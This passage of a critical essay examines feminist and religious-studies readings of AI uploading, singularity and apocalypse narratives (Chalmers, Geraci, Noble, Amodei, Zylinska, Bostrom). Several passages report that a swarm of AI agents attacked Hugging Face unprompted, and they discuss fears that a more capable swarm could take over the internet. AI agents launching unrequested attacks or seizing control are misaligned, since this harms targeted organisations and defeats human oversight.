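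Hayles doesn't think the body determines what men and women are. In Turing's imitation game, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. Turing began with a version in which the questioner had to tell a man from a woman. His biographer Andrew Hodges dismissed that version as a red herring, but Hayles thinks it matters because it showed that the person presented on the screen could differ from the body behind it. She wants people to use information technology without "fantasies of unlimited power and disembodied immortality", but she doesn't ask them to return to a natural femininity or a natural self.

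### Replacing the brain neuron by neuron

Hayles asks how anyone could believe that a mind would survive the move to a machine. One reason philosophers give is substrate independence, the thesis that a mind could run on any suitable material, not only on a living brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, defends it with a thought experiment that resembles Moravec's operation but proceeds one cell at a time.

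Suppose a tiny device learns how one of your neurons responds to every signal, then replaces that neuron. The rest of your brain receives the same signals as before, so you behave as before. More devices replace the other neurons one by one, until none of the originals is left. If you said you were conscious at the beginning, you will say so at the end. Chalmers sees three possibilities for what has happened to your consciousness in the meantime.

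If your consciousness vanished all at once, then a single neuron, or part of one, made the difference between a full mental life and none, which is very hard to believe. If it faded gradually, there was a stage when you had lost, say, all experience of sound, or saw only in black and white, yet sincerely reported that nothing had changed. You would have been badly mistaken about your own experience while still reasoning normally. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that your consciousness most likely stayed throughout. That would mean consciousness depends on how the parts affect one another rather than on what they are made of.

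An embodiment theorist, who thinks that minds depend on living bodies, has to reject a premise. The most promising one to reject is Chalmers's explicit assumption that a perfect stand-in for a neuron is possible. Neurons respond to hormones and blood chemistry as well as to signals from other neurons, and a stand-in would have to reproduce every response that matters to the mind. Chalmers allows for some of this by including other parts of the brain and by giving the upload artificial limbs and senses. He also accepts that if some of these processes can't be computed, no computer could copy them. Perhaps only another living cell could do everything a neuron does. This is the best reply available to Hayles, because it connects her claim about the body's history to a definite claim about cells.

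Someone who accepts that devices could perfectly stand in for living tissue must instead deny that the right organization is enough for consciousness. They must then accept that experience could fade while the person insists that all is well. This view is not absurd, because the devices would produce the same words whether or not any experience remained, so the words can't prove that it did. But anyone who holds it still has to explain what living tissue adds.

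Gender plays no part in either reply. The argument applies equally to women's and men's neurons, and whether a device can copy a neuron does not depend on who hopes that it can. Chalmers's article mentions gender only when he predicts that, once people have friends who are partly uploaded, doubting that those friends are conscious will seem like doubting the consciousness of people of another ethnicity or gender. A feminist could reasonably say that the thought experiment encourages readers to think of the body as a set of inputs and outputs. That claim about the thought experiment's function would be a good reason to look for what it leaves out. But to refute the argument, she would have to find something that matters to the mind and that a device could not copy.

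Even if substrate independence is true, it doesn't guarantee immortality, because an upload could be conscious without being you. Chalmers imagines that a scanner copies Dave into a computer and leaves him unharmed. The original, BioDave, has a strong claim to be Dave, so the copy, DigiDave, seems to be a kind of twin. Killing BioDave afterwards would hardly turn DigiDave into Dave. But if silicon replaced Dave's brain at one percent a month, it would be odd to say he died in any particular month. Chalmers is fairly confident that people could survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate before an operation that scanned and destroyed his brain all at once.

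In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38 percent leaned towards thinking that a person would survive teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds a copy from new matter, and 31 percent thought the person would die. Moravec's layer-by-layer operation is close to the case that Chalmers finds most hopeful, but Moravec's backup tapes are closer to DigiDave. If a copy is only a twin, the backups would comfort the patient's friends but would not save the patient. This is a serious objection to digital immortality, whether or not the wish for immortality is masculine.

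### Feminists who want to change biology

Some feminists have wanted technology to free people from biology. Shulamith Firestone argued in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970) that women's oppression began with the burdens of bearing and raising children, which made them dependent on men. She wanted artificial reproduction to relieve women of pregnancy, and society to share childcare. She did not trust the scientists of her day with the project, since few of them were women or feminists.

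Xenofeminism continues this tradition. A collective called Laboria Cuboniks launched it in the 2010s with an online manifesto that ends with the slogan "If nature is unjust, change nature!" In the abstract of a talk on AGI published by Glass Bead, a xenofeminist speaker adopts Firestone's principle that nature must never again be "a refuge of injustice". The speaker takes up the idea of AGI as an "emancipation of intelligence", the philosopher Nick Land's phrase, and links it to the long-term aim of ending the political significance of sexual difference. So a feminist can see AGI as a project worth claiming for her own purposes, not only as a male fantasy.

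In *Lo-fi & Pinkscale*, Madson calls the singularity "masculine, top-down, and universalising", but surveys several feminist movements that welcome digital technology. In the 1990s, cyberfeminists hoped virtual identities would free women from the roles others attached to their bodies. In *Glitch Feminism* (2020), Legacy Russell asks for "new skin" and sees the digital world as a place to try it on. These writers come closer than Firestone to wanting to escape the body, though Russell insists that life online and life away from the keyboard are continuous.

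Other feminists have criticized these movements. Madson finds that early cyberfeminism can now look like an escapist domain for women who had privileged access to computers. He also reports the artist Annie Goh's objection that xenofeminists, who want a universalism built from the bottom up, have done little to separate universalism from its white European history. Helen Hester, herself a member of Laboria Cuboniks, rejects the idea of a free-floating digital realm and draws attention to the physical side of technology, including who has access to devices, how manufacturing them harms the environment and where the waste goes.

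Martine Rothblatt, who defends uploading, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that only men want to leave the body. She is a transgender woman who founded the company behind Sirius satellite radio and later the drug company United Therapeutics. In *The Apartheid of Sex* (1995), she argued that society should stop sorting people into two sexes by their anatomy. She expanded the book in 2011 as *From Transgender to Transhuman*, which extended the argument from sex to species. She argued that flesh doesn't determine whether someone is a person, just as anatomy doesn't determine whether someone is a man or a woman. She expects people to store their memories and opinions in "mindfiles", from which software could build a conscious "mindclone". Her Terasem foundation commissioned BINA48, a talking robot head modelled on her wife Bina.

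Like Moravec's backups, Rothblatt's mindclones may be only twins of the people whose records they are built from, and perhaps not very close ones. But her reasons for wanting them are hard to describe as a flight from the feminine. She compares uploading with the freedom to live as a woman, and her best-known project is a portrait of her wife. A critic who said her wish must be masculine underneath would be guessing at her motive against the evidence of her writing.

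Firestone and the xenofeminists count against a different part of the critique, the claim that taking reproduction away from women's bodies is masculinist in itself. Firestone wanted this for women's sake, and Haraway's cyborg also makes the claim difficult to hold. Firestone and the xenofeminists are poor evidence about uploading, though, because they mostly want to change what bodies do, not to abandon them.

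A critic can still say that an ideal coded as male may attract anyone, as the example of anorexia suggests. This justifies keeping the word "masculinist" but gives up the claim that the wish to leave the body is a male one. A version of the wish that treats needing other people as a defect remains open to criticism. Moravec's patient still depends on the people who supply the electricity and repair the computers, though a reader of his article could easily forget them.

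### Forecasts that do not need uploading

Most predictions of AGI and superintelligence don't involve uploading human minds to computers. Chalmers's *The Singularity* begins with Good's argument about machines that design better machines. That argument requires neither uploading nor conscious machines, so an embodiment theorist could deny that uploads have experiences and still expect a superintelligence.

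Moravec also kept his prediction of human-level computers separate from his prediction of uploading. He estimated that a computer would need 100 instructions to produce each of the roughly ten million signals that the retina sends to the brain every second, or a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 10,000 to cover the whole brain, which gave ten trillion instructions per second. Based on the falling price of computing, he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years. The estimate could be badly wrong, but its accuracy doesn't depend on whether Moravec wanted to escape death. He turned to uploading only afterwards, as a way for people to keep up with the machines.

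The argument about escape applies to Moravec, to Rothblatt, and to Musk when he talks about housing minds in robots, but not to a researcher who only expects machines to surpass people. Critics could fairly object that some definitions of AGI describe intelligence without reference to the body, but using such a definition is not evidence that a researcher wants to leave his own body. Moravec did want to leave his, yet he thought the fastest way to build an intelligent machine was to start with robots that could see and move.

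## Apocalypse and salvation in talk about superintelligence

Moravec predicted that machines would overtake people and that people could join them. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, treats the two predictions as parts of one story that is much older than computers. In Jewish and Christian writing, an apocalypse is a disaster that leads to something better. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) outlines the plot that texts such as 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation share. In this plot, good people suffer because evil forces have power in the world. God will soon defeat those forces and establish a perfect kingdom. Sin has tainted human beings, so the saved need glorified, angelic bodies to live there. God has planned all this, and it is certain to happen.

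### Moravec and Kurzweil as apocalyptic writers

Geraci calls the technological version "Apocalyptic AI". He finds it mainly in popular books by Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). They see the body as the problem with the present world, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of dying. Evolution, rather than God, guarantees the outcome. Kurzweil believes that a "Law of Accelerating Returns" makes orderly systems, including human culture, advance exponentially, and that the steady improvement of computer chips is one example.

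The sudden break is the singularity. The new kingdom is cyberspace, and eventually a universe that machines have turned into one enormous thinking computer. People enter it by uploading, which replaces their mortal bodies with robotic or virtual ones. Both writers also expect a resurrection, because they think a powerful enough computer could simulate dead people so accurately that the replicas would be as good as the originals.

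The resurrection is the most striking parallel, since a forecast about faster computers doesn't need one. Kurzweil has also described his work as a "spiritual quest". But other writers whom Geraci includes fit less well. Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. The ancient texts also promise justice to people whom the wicked have wronged, which has no clear equivalent in talk about superintelligence because biological limits such as slow neurons are no one's fault.

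Geraci compares these books with ideas about robots in Japan. When Japanese factories first introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood, though he did not claim to know that they would ever be conscious. These robots have a place in an existing sacred order, so they don't have to end the present world. The comparison matters for the feminist critique because Japanese robotics has also been a mostly male field. If a masculine wish for transcendence were enough to produce the apocalyptic story, that story should be just as common in Japan. Religious tradition seems to explain at least part of the difference.

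### Adam's perfection

Geraci's comparison does not depend on gender, since a woman can also find her body slow and resent having to die. A feminist reading has to show that the story favours men or an ideal coded as male. There is some evidence in Revelation, which describes 144,000 of the redeemed as men who "have not defiled themselves with women" and portrays the wicked city as a prostitute and the holy city as a bride. Feminists who have written about the book include the theologian Catherine Keller, from whom Zylinska takes the word "counterapocalypse". But a great multitude from every nation is also saved in Revelation, and Moravec and Kurzweil use none of these female figures. A critic therefore needs another link between the religious tradition and modern technology.

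The historian David Noble argues in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that technology and religion evolved together. In a passage that In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan* quotes, he says he means this "literally and historically", not as an analogy. According to Genesis, God made Adam in his own likeness and gave him dominion over the earth. Christians believed that humanity had lost much of this perfection in the Fall. In the ninth century, the philosopher John Scotus Erigena suggested that the mechanical arts could help people recover it. Four centuries later, the friar Roger Bacon connected this idea with the approaching end of history, and hoped that useful inventions would also help people withstand the Antichrist. Francis Bacon then made recovering Adam's dominion an aim of modern science. Noble traces the same hope through nuclear weapons, spaceflight and genetic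 engineering. In AI, he thinks, it became a wish to free the immortal mind from the fallen body.

Noble discusses gender in an appendix called "A Masculine Millennium", which draws on his earlier book *A World Without Women* (1992). That book traced Western science to the celibate and misogynist culture of the medieval Church. Global Sisters Report's *World without gender* summarizes it as showing that the Church and science both aimed to make the male Adam godlike and keep Eve in subjection. Many church fathers thought that women reflected God's image incompletely. On that view, Eve had no equal perfection to recover, so restoring Adam's likeness to God was a project for men from the beginning.

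This argument has an advantage over talk of womb envy because it relies on facts about institutions rather than guesses about what individual scholars secretly wanted. Medieval universities trained men for the Church and excluded women, which can help explain why learning became a male occupation.

It is much harder to show that the same religious hope drives modern engineers. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books notes that Noble offers no statistics on their beliefs and admits that most researchers in AI and artificial life were professed agnostics or atheists. Noble also treats metaphors as convictions. When a founder of the Human Genome Project called it a "vision of the grail", Noble took this as a sign that medieval Christianity was still influential. The reviewer replies that, by the same reasoning, NASA's use of the names Mercury, Saturn and Apollo would prove that the ancient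 gods matter to modern people. Christian hopes also can't explain Japanese inventiveness or the Soviet space programme.

Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that people wanted the inventions first and found religious reasons for them afterwards. That would undermine Noble's claim about motive, but part of the feminist argument would still hold. A justification added afterwards can still imply who belongs in the work, and one based on Adam implies men. To show that it had this effect, a historian would need cases in which people used the story of Adam to keep women out.

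### Promises of abundance and warnings of extinction

The promises and warnings of today's AI builders fit the apocalyptic plot to different degrees. In an extract that ThePrint published from his book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, Geraci says that Hollywood films about the end of the world are "eschatological" but not apocalyptic, because no new and better world follows. By that standard, a warning that superintelligence will kill everyone is not apocalyptic either. Hinton, for example, does not expect human extinction to lead to anything that would make up for it.

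Promises about AI come closer to the religious story of apocalypse and salvation, though few include all of it. Musk's 2025 prediction that robots would house human consciousness includes new bodies for the saved. Hassabis's hope for an end to disease does not include them, and neither does Altman's statement the same year that OpenAI's mission is to ensure AGI "benefits all of humanity". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". Health and abundance would presumably be part of paradise, but they are also common political promises.

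In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) combines the promises and warnings in a six-step plot. In the AI version, the world is in a bad state because human bodies and minds are flawed, and a prophecy announces that technology will free people from them. A time of trials begins as workers lose their jobs, and then a superintelligence with the wrong goals threatens humanity's survival. A researcher intervenes by making it safe, and utopia follows as a life of abundance in a digital world.

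Each step matches something that people in AI have said, but the steps don't all come from the same people. Thelot takes the digital paradise from the optimists and the threat of extinction from the pessimists. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants companies to stop building it does not accept the last step. To find out whether anyone holds the whole apocalyptic belief, a critic has to look at individuals. Amodei is a good test case because he both makes large promises and gives serious warnings.

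### Amodei's request for delay

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* came fairly close to the old story of apocalypse and salvation. Its title compares civilization to a young person, and Amodei wrote of a "rite of passage" on the way to an adulthood in which powerful AI would improve everyone's life. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as calling this passage "both turbulent and inevitable" and saying that it would test "who we are as a species". A feminist critic might read this as a boy's initiation, with manhood as the reward for an ordeal, although girls go through adolescence and rites of passage too. Amodei also complained that other people's "doomerism" in 2023 and 2024 often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction".

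By September, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow AI development, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

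Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for research on making AI systems safe, without halting training.

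Amodei's account keeps parts of the old apocalyptic plot, in which danger is near and abundance lies beyond it. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which gives him good reason to want to change the present world. He also distinguishes democracies from authoritarian powers, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on sending advanced chips to China.

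But Amodei wants to prevent a sudden break. Unlike the visionaries who longed for God's kingdom, he asks for a delay of a year or two so that inspectors can check AI systems first. He also departs from apocalyptic thinking, in which the outcome is already settled. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do.

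Christian tradition also includes delay. In the Second Letter to the Thessalonians, a restrainer holds back a lawless figure, whom later readers identified with the Antichrist. The restrainer only postpones events that God has already decided, whereas Amodei thinks extra time could change the outcome.

His proposal also fits poorly with the masculinist ideal of self-sufficiency, because he wants outsiders to watch his company and governments to make its rivals accept the same scrutiny. The ideal of mastery is easier to find in his essays, for instance in his confidence that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small.

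Some readers doubt that the delay will happen. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork for an initial public offering. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists readings of the September essay that range from a marketing ploy to a proposal that is far too weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment to evaluators but says that companies have not given them the full access promised. Without a delay, the story would be much closer to the old plot, with a danger, a promise and a man who says he can lead people from one to the other.

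### Who gains from prophecy

Noble and Geraci mainly study where the story came from, while O'Sullivan asks what it does for the people who tell it. He argues that AI executives who warn of catastrophe become humanity's "reluctant guardians", whom everyone else supposedly needs for protection. Predictions can also help to fulfil themselves. Investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers move to where the funding is, and other kinds of AI go unfunded. This argument is about the story's effects, so it could be true even if every executive were sincere.

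O'Sullivan goes further when he writes about OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit". The episode shows that the company's staff and main investor had more power than its board, but not what Altman or the employees believed. Some of them may have thought that he was the best person to build AGI safely.

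He also complains that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. He mentions warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by software, and moderators who watch footage of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter it. Their suffering deserves attention whatever happens later. But it was easier to contrast real present harm with imaginary future harm when O'Sullivan published the essay in December 2025. The attack on Hugging Face has since given people who fear a loss of control an actual event to discuss.

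Thelot brings gender into the political argument by asking who gets saved. Thelot names Altman, Musk, Bostrom and Kurzweil as the main visionaries, describes them as "overwhelmingly Western, male, and technocratic", and argues that the salvation they offer would go to an elite who can afford it. The barrier is access to technology, rather than the doctrine that leaves Eve out in Noble's history. Thelot supports the argument with examples from present-day systems, such as facial recognition that misidentifies Black and brown faces. These are good reasons to ask how people would share the benefits of AI. But the examples show little about women in particular, and nobody knows what uploading would cost or whether it is possible.

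Amodei's essay is a difficult case for O'Sullivan, who says that claims of unique responsibility help companies "deflect democratic oversight". O'Sullivan suggests that governments could require developers to demonstrate safety before releasing a system, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Amodei asks for the same general kind of measures. O'Sullivan could answer that a company that helps write the rules will write ones it finds acceptable, which is a reason to examine the details of Amodei's proposal.

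Amodei's warning also gave him less authority than the theory might suggest. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei did have some success, since he notes that a White House accord with AI companies later recommended steps similar to his own.

### Climate change and nuclear war

Thelot infers that because AI warnings resemble older prophecies, they mainly reveal old, buried fears and policymakers need not worry much about them. The resemblance doesn't support that conclusion. Thelot illustrates the pattern of threat and rescue with an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment. If an astronomer discovered a real asteroid on course for the earth, the warning would fit the same pattern, but other astronomers would still need to check the orbit.

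Warnings about climate change and nuclear war can have the same form. A climate campaigner may describe a polluted world, predict disaster, call for great change and promise a cleaner future. People who warn of nuclear war predict the destruction of cities and often hope for a world without the weapons. The reviewer of Noble's book objected that Noble labelled any fear of nuclear destruction "apocalyptic", even a rational one. Because the label covers both justified and unjustified fears, we can't use it to tell them apart.

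Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events, which shows that people announce the end of the world too readily. But the list can't show that the next prediction is false, because anyone alive to read it will find that every prediction of total extinction has either failed or not yet come due. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, thinks the long record of failure casts doubt on Moravec's and Kurzweil's promises too. But he grants that they argue from actual technical achievements, which is at least more promising than relying on a vision in the night.

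Warnings about nuclear weapons, climate change and superintelligence rest on different kinds of evidence. Nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities. Climate scientists can measure the warming and explain it with well-tested physics. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so warnings about one depend on arguments about how it would behave and on observations of weaker systems, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The danger from superintelligence is less certain than the other two because of this difference in evidence, not because the warnings resemble the Book of Revelation.

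## Zylinska's feminist counterapocalypse

The apocalypse that most concerns Zylinska in *The End of Man* (2018) is the climate crisis. Her main subject is the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which human influence on the planet has become irreversible. In her account, Silicon Valley promises two escapes from the crisis. One is AI, which might upgrade human beings into something like gods, and the other is moving to another planet. She describes both as salvation from a "secularized yet godlike elsewhere".

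The book is short and ironic. Zylinska, a media theorist and artist now at King's College London, says she is not offering large-scale solutions to ecological problems. In The Believer's *Eco-Thoughts*, she places the book in "grey literature", somewhere between academic research and speculation. She mostly wants to break what Catherine Keller calls an "apocalypse habit". Zylinska explains in *Interview with Benedetta Milani* (2026) that people with this habit describe every period of instability as the end, as if only an ending could make sense of it.

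When Zylinska announced the book, she listed AI's threat to the human species among the crises it covers. But in the book itself she discusses AI almost entirely as a promise, so it is more useful for understanding dreams of salvation than warnings of extinction.

### Adam without Eve

Zylinska begins with the "tragic worldview", an idea from the Catholic philosopher Wojciech Załuski. In his account, people in early cosmic religions felt part of nature and saw death as a small interruption in a life that went on. As they came to see themselves as separate individuals, they understood that everything they loved would end, and could not accept it. Christianity promises them eternal life. Załuski thinks this change was humanity growing up, but Zylinska thinks it was how "Man" came to set himself above the rest of the world, by denying his kinship with women, people of non-binary gender, animals,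 microbes and fungi.

Załuski's history doesn't establish that last step, since women also die and have as much reason to mind dying. Zylinska needs something like Lloyd's argument that philosophers associated women with nature. With that premise, a story about humans separating from nature can also be about men separating from women. But she mostly takes the connection for granted.

Zylinska's complaint about how people tell the Anthropocene story echoes Rebecca Solnit's essay "Men Explain Things to Me", in which a man at a party lectures Solnit about a book that turns out to be her own. When the scientists considering the new epoch first met, in Berlin in 2014, their website listed 29 members, one of whom was a woman. Zylinska says she is less concerned with this number than with the story's "gendered mode and tenor", in which a wounded hero rises above the mess he has made and then repairs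 the world.

She mostly keeps to this limit in the book. She would rather quote Barack Obama than Sarah Palin on healthcare, and one of her harshest passages is about a woman, the journalist Hanna Rosin. Rosin argued in "The End of Men" (2010) that women may be better suited than men to the modern service economy. Zylinska objects that Rosin presents the results of political decisions as natural and shows too little compassion for the men who lost their jobs. She is less strict in conversation. She told The Believer that a gloomy climate essay by Jonathan Franzen was a great candidate for the "Men Explain the World to Me 2.0 prize", a joke that depends on Franzen being a man.

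The upgraded hero is "Man 2.0", and Zylinska's first example is Mark Lynas's *The God Species* (2011). Lynas used to destroy genetically modified crops, but came to believe that greens often made things worse, for instance when coal plants replaced cancelled nuclear ones, and wanted people to manage the planet scientifically. His book opens with the biologist Craig Venter, whose team got a synthetic genome to reproduce in 2010. Lynas retells the experiment as Genesis: "Let there be life." Zylinska points out that the team had to put its genome into an existing bacterial cell, so it had not made life from scratch. In her reading, Lynas's paradise contains a white Christian Adam and no Eve.

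Lynas's religious language is obvious, and the correction about the cell is the best part of Zylinska's reading, because it identifies something the story of a lone creator leaves out. The missing Eve is weaker evidence, since an author writing about energy policy may fail to mention women for mundane reasons. Zylinska's other objection, that Lynas refuses to question economic growth or "the profit principle", is political and would be just as strong if a woman had written the book. She doesn't dispute his basic case for managing the planet with the help of science, which she finds "blandly unproblematic".

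Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* (2016) is closer to the subject of AI. Harari writes that prosperous countries have largely brought famine, plague and war under control, so that sugar is now "more dangerous than gunpowder" and some people regard death as a "technical glitch". He cites Ray Kurzweil and the investors Bill Marris and Peter Thiel. Zylinska says this would make Silicon Valley's investors the "fathers of immortality". The male-birth imagery is her own and does not appear in the lines she quotes from Harari.

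Zylinska concedes that Harari is usually neutral and sometimes ironic. His conclusion that "equality is out—immortality is in" could well be a warning. She mainly objects that he still pictures a human being as self-contained, a "solipsistic Robocop". This objection is hard to reconcile with her own summary, in which Harari credits human success to cooperation and argues for veganism. She is more convincing when she says he separates humans from the other species and material things they depend on.

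### Musk, Hawking and Mars

Mars is the alternative if the upgrade takes too long. In September 2016 Musk told a congress in Guadalajara, Mexico, that humanity could stay on Earth and eventually die out, or become "a multi-planetary species". He planned to begin colonizing Mars in 2022 and to have a million people there within 40 to 100 years, but no colonists went in 2022. He said the first travellers must be "prepared to die". Zylinska calls the pictures in his talk "space porn" and describes hard, throbbing rockets that pierce the Earth's soft pink atmosphere. Rockets have that shape so they can travel through air, so much of the sexual imagery comes from her description.

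Zylinska also discusses the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote in 2016 that "the human race has no future if it doesn't go to space" and hoped to be one of the first private astronauts. She finds this unsurprising from a man who stood for the idea of the self-sufficient genius. She then turns to *Hawking Incorporated* (2012), Hélène Mialet's study of how he came to have that image. Hawking had lost his speech and most of his movement, and Mialet describes how a computer, a synthesizer, assistants and nurses together turned him into "the genius we all know". In Mialet's view, other great men of science also relied on wives, secretaries, cleaners and laboratories, but their dependence was easier to overlook.

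Mialet's study is the best evidence in the book that the ideal of self-sufficiency is misleading, because it identifies the people and machines that did the work. It also raises the fair question of who would do the nursing, cleaning and childcare on Mars. But it does not explain why Hawking wanted people to go there. His stated reasons were nuclear war, engineered viruses and other disasters. Hawking, who needed help with almost everything, is also an odd example of someone whose ideas came from a belief in self-sufficiency. A critic who thinks Mars is a poor refuge would do better to compare it with protection against the same disasters on Earth.

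### Walls and white supremacy

Zylinska also describes a political kind of escape. She translated *Summa Technologiae* by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, which imagines a civilization that receives more information from nature than it can handle. Such a civilization might enclose itself in an artificial reality, "a world within a world". Lem called this encystment, and Zylinska applies the word to border walls, immigration bans and Brexit. Cultures of Energy (2019), a podcast that interviewed her, took her central argument to be that Silicon Valley's faith in technology and white supremacist populism are closely related.

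In her account, the fear that a certain kind of man is about to disappear connects them. Zylinska asks whether the idea of the Anthropocene has fed white supremacy by offering a way to contain that fear. Her most striking evidence is a newspaper's statement that members of the American far right think white people are "melting away like the icecaps", but the comparison comes from the journalist's summary of their views. The theory also doesn't fit Donald Trump very well. He is one of her main examples of a populist, yet he has repeatedly called climate change a hoax. She allows that the populist response to the planetary crisis may be unwitting, but that makes it hard to know what would count against the theory. People also complained that immigrants would overwhelm them long before anyone had heard of the Anthropocene.

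### Bostrom's three propositions

Zylinska treats Bostrom's simulation argument as one more escapist dream, a form of "time travel without relocation or expense". In 2003 Bostrom argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Humanity is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, when it would have enormous computing power.
2. Posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
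3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

Let *f* be the share of civilizations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, and *N* the average number of simulated histories that each of those civilizations runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the share of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is *fN* / (*fN* + 1). For example, if one civilization in a hundred reaches that stage and each of those runs a million simulations, *fN* is 10,000 and more than 99.9 percent of such people live in simulations. The share is small only if *f* or *N* is tiny, and the first two propositions cover those cases.

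Zylinska quotes the three propositions but introduces them as a "credo". She grants in passing that Bostrom does not say the third is the true one, but then writes about "his simulated world" as if he had asserted that we live in one. She discusses him together with Musk and Sam Altman, who she says embraced the idea. Her later discussion drops the first proposition, which is about extinction and would offer billionaires little comfort.

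Zylinska thinks the simulation theory appeals to the rich because it promises that everything will change while they stay in charge. For support, she quotes a passage in which Bostrom compares the people running a simulation to gods. But in the same passage, Bostrom adds that all of these gods, except those at the fundamental level of reality, are subject to more powerful ones. If Musk lives in a simulation, whoever runs it has as much power over him and his fortune as over everyone else in it.

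A better target would be Bostrom's assumption of substrate independence, without which the simulated people might have no experiences. Zylinska rejects this assumption, but she describes it as the conviction that life is a set of computational processes, when it concerns only minds. She replies, following critical posthumanism, that life is a process of whole organisms. That may be true, but it does not settle whether something that isn't alive could be conscious.

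### Mushrooms, vulnerability and Gaia

Zylinska's alternative to all these escapes begins with Keller's idea of a counterapocalypse, developed in *Apocalypse Now and Then* (1996). Someone who practises it admits to speaking apocalyptically, and imitates the solemn tone of apocalypse ironically to interrupt the habit. Zylinska's title, for example, sounds like a prophecy of extinction, but she expects the end of the white Christian man's position as the main subject of history. She told The Believer that she neither predicts nor desires the extinction of white men. She also wants to keep the intensity of apocalypse and its "drive for justice".

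Zylinska replaces this man with a self that consists of relations. She follows Donna Haraway and the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad in thinking that relations come before separate people and things, though we usually assume the reverse. On this view, we carve separate things out of relations, so we have to answer for where we cut and for the value we give to what we cut out. She doesn't think that people can give up a human point of view, and she has little patience with attempts to think like a bat or float like a jellyfish.

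The next idea comes from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who followed the matsutake mushroom, a delicacy in Japan, to the forests of Oregon in *The Mushroom at the End of the World* (2015). The pickers there are Southeast Asian immigrants and white Americans who have left regular employment, some by choice. Tsing calls such lives precarious, meaning "life without the promise of stability", and proposes that precarity is now the normal condition. She also uses the word to mean vulnerability to others, who may harm us but whom we need to survive. She thinks a species stays alive by collaborating with others and letting them change it.

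Drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, Judith Butler argues that other people's vulnerability morally obliges us to justify our comfort while they are in danger. This applies even to people whom the media call enemies of the state. Everyone is vulnerable, but political circumstances make some people far more vulnerable than others. Zylinska reads Tsing as extending Butler's ethics to other species.

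Her last source is the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, who writes about the Earth as Gaia. As Public Seminar (2015) explains, Gaia is the first mother in Greek myth, and James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis popularized the name with a theory that organisms and their environments form self-regulating systems. Stengers's Gaia is a blind and indifferent power whose intrusion forces people to respond. This suits Zylinska, who does not want to replace a masterful Man with a kindly Mother Nature. Although the book never makes the comparison, people who fear superintelligence expect a machine with its own goals to be similarly "indifferent to our reasons and our projects", as Stengers writes of Gaia.

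If the Earth does not exist for our benefit, no paradise is waiting at the end. Zylinska therefore takes a more modest aim from Tsing, who wants "good-enough" worlds that are "always imperfect and under revision". Tsing adds that nobody can hope for harmony once they count pests and diseases among the creatures they live with.

### *Exit Man*

The book contains a link to *Exit Man*, a six-minute film that Zylinska made mostly from her own photographs, though each work can stand alone. The photographs come from what she calls a "local museum of the Anthropocene", which she had been building for several years. The Believer describes slowly dissolving black-and-white images of plastic toy animals, toothy skulls and a sign that reads, "the lifestyle you ordered is currently out of stock", among others. A distorted voice reads text adapted from the book and asks what kinds of coexistence we want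 if "unbridled progress is no longer an option".

The film is partly an answer to the critic Nicholas Mirzoeff, who argues that people can only picture, not see, a process that has lasted at least 250 years. Zylinska thinks the usual pictures, such as large photographs of empty industrial landscapes, pacify viewers. The film's toys and shop signs are a sensible alternative because they connect the crisis with ordinary life, but its skulls and eerie voice appear in many stories about the end of the world. Presumably this is the ironic imitation that Keller recommends, but a viewer who hadn't read the book could easily miss the irony.

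### Politics or psychology

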